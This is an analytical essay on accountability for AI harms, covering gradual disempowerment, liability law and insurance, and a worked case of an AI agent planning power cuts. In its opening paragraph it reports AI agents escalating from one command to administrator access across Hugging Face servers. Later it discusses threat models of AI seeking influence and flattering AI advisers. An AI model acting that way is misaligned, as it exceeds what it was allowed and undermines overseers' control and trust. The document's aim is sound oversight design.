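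The loop also has to be faster than the system it controls. OpenAI's agents went from running a command on one Hugging Face server to having administrator access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. OpenAI now expects staff to pause a system within 30 minutes of a severe alert unless they can show that the alert is false. A benefits agency that reviews its AI agent's log every Monday could take up to a week to notice a problem.

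## Whether people could lose influence while every system obeys

Some researchers think people could lose control of society even if every AI system does what its owner asks, because the things that thousands of organisations ask of their machines may add up to something that hardly anyone wants. A manager who regularly reads her AI agent's log will sooner or later notice if the agent breaks a rule, but she will find nothing wrong if it has done what its owner asked.

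### Getting what is easy to measure

In *What failure looks like*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019) describes one way people could lose influence while every system obeys. He contrasts goals that are easy to measure with those that aren't. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and count which ones work. It is much harder to help Bob decide whether electing Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because there is no quick result to check the advice against. Machine learning widens the gap between how well people can pursue the two kinds of goal, since it lets them search an enormous number of strategies for the one that scores best.

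In this scenario, companies raise their profits, increasingly by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Police forces reduce complaints by creating a false sense of security. Advisers convince investors who want to do good that they are doing it. Every system scores well on its own measure, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong. Unlike the agents' attack on Hugging Face, this scenario, from the first half of *What failure looks like*, doesn't require any system to disobey anyone. The second half describes systems that come to seek influence for themselves and could cause a sudden breakdown.

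Organisations run by people optimise for bad measures too. Robodebt's false debts looked like savings until claimants took the government to court. Christiano expects people to become less able to correct such errors as machines get better at hitting their targets. But his account is a story, and it gives no way to estimate how fast this would happen or whether people would adapt.

### Are cleverer agents more dangerous?

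The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that this fear does not fit what economists know about delegation. They call the person who delegates a task the principal and whoever carries it out the agent. The principal can't see everything the agent knows and does, so the agent may be able to earn more than the job would otherwise pay. Economists call the extra an agency rent. Suppose a financial adviser would do a job for £1,000, but her client can't easily tell careful from careless advice. He pays her £1,300, which includes a rent of £300, so that she has something to lose if he catches her being careless.

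Hanson thinks it plausible that rents and other losses grow roughly in proportion to the value of the agents' work. If AI agents double that value, their owners may lose twice as much to them but also keep twice as much. Christiano's argument, as Hanson reads it, requires losses to grow so much faster that people end up worse off than before, and Hanson knows of no research that supports this. Economists' models usually assume perfectly rational agents, who typically earn only modest rents. Hanson asks readers to imagine a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a monarch, choosing someone to manage a fortune or a kingdom. He thinks it far from obvious that the child would do worse with a more capable manager, and suspects the opposite.

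The history of real child monarchs makes delegation look less safe. Edward V became king of England at twelve, in 1483. His uncle Richard, whose job was to protect him, took the throne and probably had him killed. Athitayawong, the ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya in what is now Thailand, lost his throne to his chief minister after 36 days. Plenty of adult rulers also lost their thrones to advisers, so we could blame the gap in ability only if children lost theirs more often. But the cases do suggest that an agent's restraint depends on who can punish him. A rich child today has courts to protect her from a dishonest trustee, while Edward had nobody strong enough to stop Richard.

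Most economic models of delegation take such courts for granted. They also usually assume the principal knows every action open to the agent, and they rarely include an agent much cleverer than the principal. Small changes in assumptions can produce very different results. Modest rents in these models are therefore weak evidence about an AI system that might think of something its owner never imagined, though they are no evidence for Christiano's scenario either.

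Hanson may also have been looking for the wrong kind of loss. A minister who saved an ordinary share of the king's taxes every year could eventually pay for an army of his own, even though no single year's rent would look alarming. Christiano's scenario requires only this kind of accumulation, in which people get richer while their share of influence shrinks. It is unclear whether AI systems could accumulate anything, because at present companies own them, keep the income and can switch them off. Existing economic models don't settle the dispute, though economists could build new ones to estimate how large the rents might be.

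### Why institutions serve people at all

People's share of influence might also shrink without any cunning on the part of AI agents. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue for this in six steps:

1. The economy, the state and culture broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. People keep it that way partly on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because these systems need human work and thought.
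3. If AI does the work and the thinking instead, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards things that harm people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, as when a company uses its wealth to change the law.
6. If all of them drift away from what people want, people may no longer be able to command resources or influence outcomes, and at worst may not be able to keep themselves alive.

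Much of the argument depends on the second step, which is easy to overlook because every society so far has needed human work. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70%. Even an autocrat needs people to staff his police and army, and they may refuse to fire on a crowd. Harmful ideologies have also been limited, because a community that ruined itself could no longer spread its beliefs.

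The third step involves more than many people losing their jobs. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and a boycott works because customers have money to withhold. Voting depends less directly on work, but a government that ignores an election result has to worry about unrest and whether the police will obey. AI could replace the strikers, leave households with less to spend and help a government predict and suppress protests.

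People could lose influence without anyone planning it. Competition pushes firms to drop human oversight, as in Critch and Russell's production web, and governments face similar pressure from other countries. People may also stop training for work that they expect AI to take over, which would make replacing them more necessary. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people live well but control less and less of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Relative disempowerment would be easy to miss, because incomes and public services might both be better than ever.

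### From wages to votes

To see how taxes and political voice are linked, imagine a country that taxes wages at 25% and profits at 30%. AI then doubles the country's output and takes over most of the work.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output | £1,000 billion | £2,000 billion |
| Wages | £600 billion | £200 billion |
| Profits | £400 billion | £1,800 billion |
| Tax on wages | £150 billion | £50 billion |
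| Tax on profits | £120 billion | £540 billion |
| Share of this tax that comes from wages | 56% | 8% |

The government can now pay workers' households £300 billion a year and still have slightly more left over than before. The households have the same £450 billion to spend after tax, so nobody has to be poorer, but two-thirds of that money now comes from the government. A strike used to put more than half of this government revenue at risk and now threatens only 8%, while workers who anger the government could lose most of their income.

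Redistribution solves the economic problem by making everyone depend more on the state, at a time when the state has less reason to listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues call this "shifting the burden". They compare it to the situation in rentier states, which live largely on income such as oil revenue and so can be less responsive to their citizens.

The comparison is suggestive, but oil money doesn't always have this effect. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Retired people pay little tax on wages, yet politicians court them because they vote. Laws and habits can evidently outlast the economic need that helped create them. But Norway still needs its teachers, soldiers and tax officials, and pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves. No country has yet been able to function with almost no one working.

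### Would a few people keep control?

The researcher Tom Davidson accepts that most people could lose influence in this way, but doubts that everyone would. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes written after a couple of days on the subject, he argues that the convincing versions of this scenario either depend on misaligned AI or end with power concentrated in a few people. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human and can have AI invest it for them. If AI systems do earn wages, competition may push these down to the cost of running them, and governments can tax anything above that.

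Davidson makes a similar argument about the state. He can't see how the few dozen people who run the leading countries and AI companies would lose power if they had truthful advisers more capable than any human. The advisers would warn them, and such a small group should be able to coordinate. He guesses that everybody losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He adds that handing decisions to aligned AI could be very good, since people are often selfish and incompetent.

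Davidson also tried to write a convincing version of the scenario himself. In it, about 20 AI companies compete in several rival blocs, and customers prefer AI that flatters them, so companies stop offering AI that tells unwelcome truths. Eventually even the companies' own executives have no adviser who will warn them. Davidson found this more persuasive than he had expected, but still didn't consider it a large risk.

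In the comments below *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit replied that he doesn't think his argument requires misaligned AI, as long as "aligned" has its common meaning, that a system does what its developer wants and resolves conflicts between those wants tolerably well. Shares and welfare payments protect people only while a state enforces their rights, so people who rely on them depend more on the state. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but a single confiscation can ruin someone who lives entirely on shares. Kulveit also rejects the idea that people with money will keep culture on their side, because culture shapes what people want, so whoever produces most of it influences what they will spend their money on.

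The disagreement is partly about how strong competition is. Suppose two companies bid for the same contracts. One lets its AI make every decision, while the other has its directors approve each bid, which takes a day. If speed wins the contracts, the company that delegates more will survive. But its shareholders still own the profits and can replace the board, so they can still take the decisions back. They lose that power only if using it would put the company out of business, or if they no longer understand enough to know when to use it. Both are plausible where competition is fierce enough, but nobody has shown that it would be that fierce in most of the economy.

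### Whom government AI would serve

Davidson and Kulveit also disagree about whose wishes AI in government would follow. Kulveit assumes that it will serve the institution, because he thinks the people nominally in charge of a large organisation often serve it more than they direct it. Officials would then end up approving whatever the system proposed, as the Ming emperors in *The Chancellor Trap* did with their secretaries' drafts. If AI instead served a particular person, such as a president, Kulveit would see that as a move from a republic to a personal dictatorship, which he expects both the state and its citizens to resist.

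Davidson asks why the people in office would let this happen when they could foresee it and change the AI's goals. He also asks why AI that served the state would not pursue the state's formal purposes, such as protecting its people. One possible answer is that an institution's formal purpose can differ from what it rewards. Australia's welfare department existed to support people, but its Robodebt scheme was designed to recover money from them.

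The invented benefits agency could face either problem. If its AI takes orders from the minister personally, she can tell it to delay payments in districts that voted against her, and no clerk will be there to refuse or call a journalist. If the AI instead serves the agency's existing rules and targets, it will ignore that order. But it may also hinder a newly elected minister who wants to treat families more generously, by giving her forecasts and drafts that favour the old policy.

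Good civil servants avoid both extremes by carrying out a new minister's lawful orders and refusing unlawful ones. Developers could train AI to do the same, so Kulveit's alternatives are not the only ones. But courts would still have to decide which orders were lawful, and parliament would have to be able to change the law and make sure the system followed it. This solution therefore needs strong human institutions, and Kulveit and Davidson disagree about whether those institutions would stay strong.

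### How kings lost their power

Kulveit illustrates the difference between formal and real power with HMRC, the tax authority that stopped the Child Benefit payments. It works in the king's name, and its predecessors collected customs from about the thirteenth century. Early kings had a lot of say over customs duties and could spend the money, while the present king has the title but practically no say.

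A commenter on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I defied Parliament and was executed. James II also defied it and lost his throne to a successor who accepted much tighter limits. After the American and French revolutions, British monarchs gave up most of their remaining power without a fight, having seen what could happen to those who refused. On this reading, the closest parallel would be the more familiar fear that AI systems violently take over a few countries and the others then surrender, rather than a gradual loss of influence.

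Another comment mentions persuasion. The French court read Voltaire although he was hostile to its privileges, because few of its defenders were as witty, and some aristocrats came to agree with writers like him. AI could likewise write most of what people read and argue for giving AI more power. But AI would also make talent abundant, so if a small share of AI-written material is enough to keep people entertained, the side arguing for human control could compete even with far less money.

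The history fits Davidson's view in one way, since powerful people noticed they were losing influence and fought to keep it. It also fits Kulveit's, because they lost it anyway while their titles and signatures carried on as before. But the history has a serious weakness as a guide to AI, because the power kings lost went to other people, first to parliaments and later to voters. It can't show what would happen if influence passed to systems that nobody could vote out.

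### What researchers have measured

Researchers have better data on individuals than on institutions. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors were at Anthropic, and the other two had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*. The team looked for conversations that could lead people to form false beliefs, make moral judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values.

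A severe risk of distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds of severe risk were rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. With moderate cases included, the rate was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle and below 1% in those about software development.

These figures mostly describe what could happen. Users showed signs of having actually adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations. In 0.018%, they seemed to have acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it. Both figures are probably underestimates, because people who realise their mistake later may never tell the chatbot. But the classifiers sometimes made errors, and the study covered only one company's product. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations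 rated by users, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't tell how much of the rise came from changes in the models, the users or who chose to leave a rating.

The study has only a limited bearing on whole institutions. It describes gradual disempowerment as more permanent and structural than what it measured, and a person can lose political influence without ever using a chatbot. It suggests one untested connection between the two, which is that teams of people and AI might outcompete people working alone, even if the teams' work reflects human values less well. A more useful result for an agency is that users rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk more favourably than average. If its staff react the same way, they may report being happy with an AI adviser that is weakening their judgement.

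A good index of human influence would be more relevant, if someone could build one. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major company decisions made mainly by AI, how much AI spends without supervision, and the complexity of new laws. Most of these could be measured, but they show how much people rely on AI rather than whether people could still overrule it.

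Two papers from 2026 define scales. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a notional one that runs from 0, where people have no meaningful influence, to 1, where their influence is strong. It leaves open how that influence is divided among people, so the same score could describe a democracy or a country that a few people control. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) has a formal index for one person who takes advice from an AI:

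disempowerment = what the person could have achieved alone − what they can now expect to achieve

The index measures both amounts by the goals the person started with. If a man could have reached 10 alone and can now expect 7, the index is 3. A helpful adviser would make it negative. The index would miss advice that changed what he wanted, because the paper leaves changing goals for later work. It would also be hard to apply to a country, whose citizens start with conflicting goals and can't know how they would have fared without AI.

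*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) does model whole institutions. Governments in the model keep spending on visible crises and run down the expert staff who could plan ahead or challenge a machine's decisions. They then hand over more decisions to machines, and the remaining staff lose more of their skill. In the simulation, human capacity falls past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years, or within 25 to 35 years if people have formal ways to contest decisions. These figures depend on how strong Sahoo assumes each effect to be, so they aren't a forecast. But parts of the mechanism resemble what happened to Bainbridge's operators, who lost skills they no longer used.

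### Accountability depends on the influence at risk

In this case, a forum gets its power to question and punish from the same human influence that people are losing. Testing the case by supposing full accountability therefore means changing other parts of it too, which is not necessary for a hijacked power grid or a market crash.

Robodebt's victims needed a good deal of influence to get their money back. Someone had to complain, lawyers had to take the case, a judge had to understand how income averaging worked, and the government had to obey the court and pay. A future government might not need the work or taxes of the people it has wronged, and AI might write its rules and check its decisions. A minister would still be responsible, and a court could still summon her. But the judges might need more AI to explain what the department's AI did, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, and the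 government might lose little by ignoring the ruling.

Stronger accountability now, while courts and voters still have power, would reduce part of the risk. A director who must answer for the long-term effects of a handover has a reason to keep experienced caseworkers and preserve a way to reverse the handover. But she answers only for her own agency. Suppose people's influence starts at 1 on the scale from 0 to 1, and each of 300 public bodies hands over work in a way that removes 1% of what remains. Together they reduce it to about 0.05, though each director can truthfully say that her decision made almost no difference. Real losses would not be equal, and people might win some influence back, but an inquiry that examined one director at a time could still clear all 300.

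How far this risk is separate from weak human accountability depends on whether Davidson or Kulveit and colleagues are right. If Davidson is right, a few owners and officials may end up with nearly all the power. They could explain themselves and deserve blame, but no court or electorate would be strong enough to make them answer. This would be a familiar failure of accountability on a much larger scale, but with a new cause, because earlier rulers always needed other people's work. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, those few people could not change course either, so holding them to account would achieve no more than punishing a reviewer who has 14 seconds for each case.

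Davidson suggests leaving much of the work on this problem until later, because a gradual loss of influence gives people time to understand it and respond. That is reasonable as long as they notice the loss while they can still reverse it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines disempowerment as permanent only when there is no realistic way to restore people's influence. Today, a court that orders an agency to bring back human appeals can expect officials to obey. The same order may have no effect if the agency has dismissed everyone who knew how to hear an appeal and the government no longer fears the court or the voters.

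## Choosing safeguards that fit each risk

Keeping staff who know how to hear appeals protects a benefits agency against loss of control, but it doesn't keep an intruder out of the payment system. An assessor therefore has to match each safeguard to the cause of the harm, then check that it doesn't make another risk worse.

| Risk | Safeguards that act on the cause | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
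| Nobody answers for errors | Liability, independent audit, appeals | Much of their effect comes after the harm |
| Attack | Limited permissions, separate networks | They slow down legitimate work |
| Failures that spread | Different suppliers, automatic trading halts | Duplication costs money, and some services cannot pause |
| Loss of control | Reversible steps, tested shutdown, manual fallback | Staff need training for work they rarely do |
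| Slow loss of influence | Limits on dependence, tracking of human influence | Hardly anyone has tested them |

A safeguard that works in one system may be useless in another. A five-second halt helped steady futures prices in the Flash Crash, but a power grid can't stop for five seconds while engineers decide what to do. A shutdown switch is of little use until staff have used it in a drill, which also shows whether the fallback can take over.

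Little evidence supports the proposals for countering people's slow loss of influence. Kulveit and colleagues' indicators would show how much people depend on AI, but wouldn't reduce that dependence. Formal ways to contest decisions slow the loss in Sahoo's simulation, but that result may not hold in a real institution. US Senator Mark Warner has proposed a fund for retraining workers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Retraining preserves people's bargaining power only if employers still need the workers. An agency could also let each approval expire after a few years and have people decide some cases, but nobody knows how many cases would be enough.

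### What liability can do

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot answered that passengers could apply up to 90 days after buying a ticket, even if they had already travelled. Under the rule on another page of the site, passengers could not apply after travelling, and Air Canada refused him a refund.

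In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, which he called "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page, and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

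A small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts, but the law firm Dickinson Wright expects American courts to agree with it (*It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent*, 2026). The case was also unusually simple. One company ran the chatbot, Moffatt had kept a screenshot, and the loss could be calculated from the fares. Even so, the decision came almost 15 months after Moffatt first requested a refund. Rivers also had to find that Air Canada had been careless, and carelessness could be much harder to prove in a case about a power company's control system.

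The European Union is removing that obstacle for some kinds of harm. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for defective software even if nobody was careless. It applies to products that first reach the market or enter service from 9 December 2026.

The Directive would have helped with several problems in earlier cases. A claimant with a plausible case can ask a court to make the defendant disclose evidence, which Horizon's subpostmasters struggled to obtain. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. Courts judging whether a product is defective must also consider its ability to keep learning, its foreseeable interactions with other products and its cybersecurity. A manufacturer of defective software can't reduce what it owes a victim by showing that a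 hacker contributed to the damage.

But under these rules, only individuals can claim, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't purely for business, and loss of private data. They don't cover a wrongly stopped benefit payment or money that an AI agent loses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that the bank JPMorgan Chase has warned customers they will bear an agent's losses if they give it their login details. A manufacturer also avoids liability if it proves that scientific knowledge at the time was too limited for anyone to discover the defect, which leaves part of Matthias's responsibility gap open.

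A directive also needs national laws to put it into effect. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that Ireland had not even published a draft law five days before the deadline. In the UK, the Law Commission has proposed similar treatment for software, but its final report is not due until late 2027, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

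The EU withdrew a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, that would have made it easier to sue over other harms from AI when somebody was at fault. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discuss the gaps this left. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that lawmakers disagree about bringing such rules back. Italy now has its own rules, which let courts presume that an AI system caused the harm unless the defendant shows otherwise, and let victims sue the liability insurer directly.

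Meanwhile, the EU has delayed duties meant to prevent harm. Its AI Act will require risk management, logs and human oversight for high-risk systems, including those in critical infrastructure and essential public services. Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone software and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. So for about a year, someone injured by new high-risk software may be able to sue a manufacturer that the AI Act doesn't yet require to keep logs.

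American law has a different gap. Its hacking offences generally require a person to have acted knowingly or intentionally, but a company may not know that its agent is breaking into a server. The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced on 1 October 2026, is meant to close that gap. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, it would make operators liable if they knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they had reason to know the agent could hack but left out reasonable safeguards.

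On 18 November, Crowell & Moring still listed the bill as a proposal that the next Congress might consider. Even if it passes, it would cover only hacking, so it probably wouldn't apply to an agent that wrongly cut off a hospital's power through its own valid account.

Contracts can shift the cost of harm to someone less able to prevent it. Dickinson Wright quotes a large AI provider's terms, which make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. The EU Directive stops a manufacturer from using such a clause against an injured person, but leaves businesses considerable freedom to agree on who finally pays. A benefits agency that accepts these terms will pay for errors in a model it can't inspect or correct, and the supplier will have less reason to look for them. The agency would do better to insist that the supplier pay for faults in the parts only the supplier can change.

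### When the harm is bigger than the company

Even a perfect liability law cannot take more from a company than the company owns. The legal economist Steven Shavell analysed this in 1986 as the judgment-proof problem. A firm worth $10 billion that could cause $1 trillion of harm can lose at most 1% of that amount.

If the disaster had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, its average cost would be $1 billion a year to society but only $10 million to the firm. A safeguard that halved the chance would save society $500 million a year and the firm $5 million. If the safeguard cost $100 million a year, it would be worth the money to society, but a firm that considers only money wouldn't buy it. Doubling the damages would make no difference, because the firm couldn't pay them.

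Murphy wants the heads of AI companies to face prison, which could deter them even when their firm can't pay. But a conviction requires proof of guilt, and prison sentences have an upper limit too.

The usual remedy is to require the firm to buy insurance. If it had to insure against the full $1 trillion, the premium would be at least $1 billion a year. An insurer that could verify the safeguard might halve the premium, so the firm would spend $100 million to save $500 million. This works only if the insurer can tell a careful firm from a careless one. Otherwise both pay the same premium, and insurance may make the firm less careful by protecting its assets.

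In practice, no insurer could promise to pay $1 trillion. If the law required $50 billion of insurance on top of the firm's own $10 billion, the safeguard would save the firm about $30 million a year, still much less than the safeguard costs.

Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports on a discussion in Washington of the Price-Anderson Act, a model from the nuclear industry. The law makes reactor operators buy private insurance and share the cost of a larger accident, up to a limit. Sharing the cost gives each operator a reason to care about the others' safety. The panel's experts noted that AI risk is harder to price because the technology changes quickly and different companies' systems may have the same weaknesses. An insurer whose customers all use the same AI system could receive all their claims on the same day.

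Insurance is therefore more promising for moderate harms, where insurers can afford to pay and can learn from past claims. For the largest harms, a regulator that knows which safeguard it wants has good reason to require it directly. The EU Directive also lets countries set up funds to compensate victims of insolvent companies, preferably without public money. These funds help victims but make companies more careful only if riskier companies must contribute more.

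### When safeguards conflict

A remote override lets an engineer stop an agent from home at any hour, but an intruder with the engineer's password can use it too. The override is less dangerous if it can stop the agent and start a prepared fallback but can't issue new commands. An attacker could still stop the agent at the worst moment, so the fallback has to be able to cope with that.

The same problem could arise on a national scale. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a US bill, still in committee in late November, that would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their largest AI systems. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after a serious incident. The bill covers only systems that an operator offers to others, that cost over $100 million in computing to train, and that earned the operator at least $500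 million in the previous year. Many organisations may depend on such a system, so shutting it down to stop one dangerous agent could also stop hospitals' booking systems and benefit payments. The government would then be causing the kind of shared failure that other safeguards are meant to prevent. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing, so the attack on Hugging Face might not have counted.

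A compulsory human signature can be just as troublesome. Chris Painter, METR's president, told senators that agents often do too much, too quickly, for people to supervise in detail (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). Requiring a signature for every action anyway gives the public someone to blame without changing what the system does. In Italy, it is now a crime to omit mandatory human oversight of a high-risk system if the omission endangers people's safety, Mondaq reports. Managers who fear prosecution may add signatures whether or not the people signing have time to read. A court or regulator could discourage this by asking how many planted errors the reviewers had caught.

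The safety accord that AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026 is voluntary. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) quotes Nat Purser, who works for an institute that wants compulsory audits, as saying that more powerful models are harder to oversee. But audits can also push agencies towards the same supplier. If a government can afford to audit only one, every agency has a good reason to choose it. The audit makes a fault less likely, but any fault it misses will affect all the agencies at once. Auditing a second supplier would help, provided the two don't rely on the same model, although the government would then have two systems to defend against attack.

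### Deciding whose power to cut

An invented electricity company in an EU country serves two million people. On a very cold evening, the national grid operator may order it to cut demand by a tenth within ten minutes to prevent a wider blackout. The company's network has 400 sections of about 5,000 people each, so it has to disconnect 40 sections, which cuts off about 200,000 people. Every two hours it reconnects them and disconnects another 40. Dispatchers now follow a printed rota, but the company wants an AI agent to choose the sections and open the breakers itself.

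The rota takes no account of who lives where. When the company replays ten past shortages, the rota cuts off an average of 300 homes with registered breathing equipment at a time, and the agent cuts off 90. Rejecting the agent would therefore mean cutting off more of these homes, though the comparison leaves out people who never registered their equipment.

| What the assessor checks | What the company reports |
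|---|---|
| Decision speed | The agent chooses in 20 seconds, then opens one breaker a second |
| Override time | In a drill, staff took 6 minutes to notice a fault and stop the agent |
| Fallback capacity | Six dispatchers can each open one breaker a minute |
| Dependencies | A cloud provider, the mobile phone network and the medical register |

The agent would finish in a minute, while six dispatchers need almost seven. Both meet the ten-minute deadline, so speed is not a good reason to let the agent operate the breakers. Simple automatic relays already handle emergencies that need a response within seconds, and the company should not give the agent access to those relays.

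The override is too slow for an agent that controls breakers. In six minutes a faulty or hijacked agent could open 360 of them and cut off 1.8 million people. A separate device with fixed rules could limit the outage to 45 sections, or 225,000 people, at once. It could also protect 40 sections with hospitals and waterworks. If the grid operator ordered a deeper cut, two dispatchers would have to raise the limit by hand in the control room.

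The company plans to pay for the agent by cutting each shift from six dispatchers to two. Two people would need 20 minutes to open 40 breakers by hand. Four would need the full ten minutes, leaving no time to decide. The company therefore has to keep all six, which removes most of the savings it expected.

The agent runs in a cloud provider's data centre and would reach the breakers through the mobile network. If it cut power to the phone masts, their batteries might last only a few hours, and it could then lose the connection it needs to restore supply. A neighbouring company plans to buy the same agent, so one error could affect both regions in the same cold spell. Dispatchers with a printed rota and a private radio link to the substations could still work despite either problem.

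Someone also has to decide what the agent should aim for. If it minimises economic losses, it may keep cutting off poor districts, where an hour without power costs businesses less, and if it minimises complaints, it may cut off people who rarely complain. The regulator could consult the public, publish the priorities and require that no section lose power twice until every unprotected section has lost it once. With 360 unprotected sections, a full round would take 18 hours. The agent would lose much of its advantage in a shortage that long, because every unprotected section would lose power. In a shorter one, it could leave the sections with the most breathing equipment until last.

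Because nobody can hear an appeal in ten minutes, people need a way to correct the medical register before winter and to seek compensation afterwards. If a defect in the agent contributed to a death, the family might be able to claim from the agent's manufacturer under the EU Directive. If the company developed the agent itself, the Directive would treat it as the manufacturer. A restaurant couldn't use the Directive to claim for spoiled food.

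The assessor approves the agent as an adviser for one winter but refuses to let it operate the breakers. The agent receives a copy of the network data and can send back only a proposed plan. A program with fixed rules checks that the plan cuts enough demand, spares the protected sections and disconnects no one out of turn. A dispatcher then has two minutes to accept the plan. If the dispatcher doesn't, the rota applies. The whole process takes nine minutes, including 20 seconds for the agent and just under seven minutes for the breakers.

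Two minutes gives the dispatcher only three seconds per section, which is too short to check each choice properly. The fixed-rule program and the tests before winter have to provide that check. The dispatcher can still reject the whole plan because of something the agent doesn't know, such as a flood that has filled a school with evacuees.

The approval also requires two drills each winter with the agent switched off, and it expires in spring unless the company shows that the agent protected people better than the rota. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet, so the company has to write its own requirements for logs and testing into the contract. If the grid operator shortened the deadline to two minutes, dispatchers would not have time to open the breakers. The assessor might then allow automatic switching, but only for a plan that people had checked in advance.

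### What naming an executive changes

The company makes its chief operating officer answerable for the agent. She has the authority to stop using it and will lose her job if neglect leads to a disaster. This gives her a strong reason to refuse when the finance director again asks to cut dispatchers. She is also more likely to attend the drills, correct the medical register and reject a contract that makes her company solely responsible for the supplier's errors. If people are harmed, the regulator and the victims' families know whom to question.

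She can't make an attacker answer to the regulator, and she doesn't control the mobile network or the neighbouring company's choice of agent. If someone's breathing machine stops because of a mistake that careful testing missed, dismissing her won't bring that person back. The limit of 45 sections and the manual fallback reduce these dangers whether or not anyone blames her.

Fear of blame could also push her towards a worse choice. If someone dies under the agent's plan, she has to explain why she trusted a machine, even if the printed rota would have cut off three times as many homes with breathing equipment. Had she used the rota, she could say that she followed the established procedure. The regulator can reduce this pressure by judging both methods by the harm they cause over a whole winter.

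After ten winters, the dispatchers may have accepted all of the agent's plans and forgotten how to make their own. They could still pass each drill by following the rota, and the executive could truthfully report that they had met every deadline. To test whether they could still overrule the agent, she would have to give them a difficult shortage without the agent's plan or the rota and ask them to decide whose power to cut.
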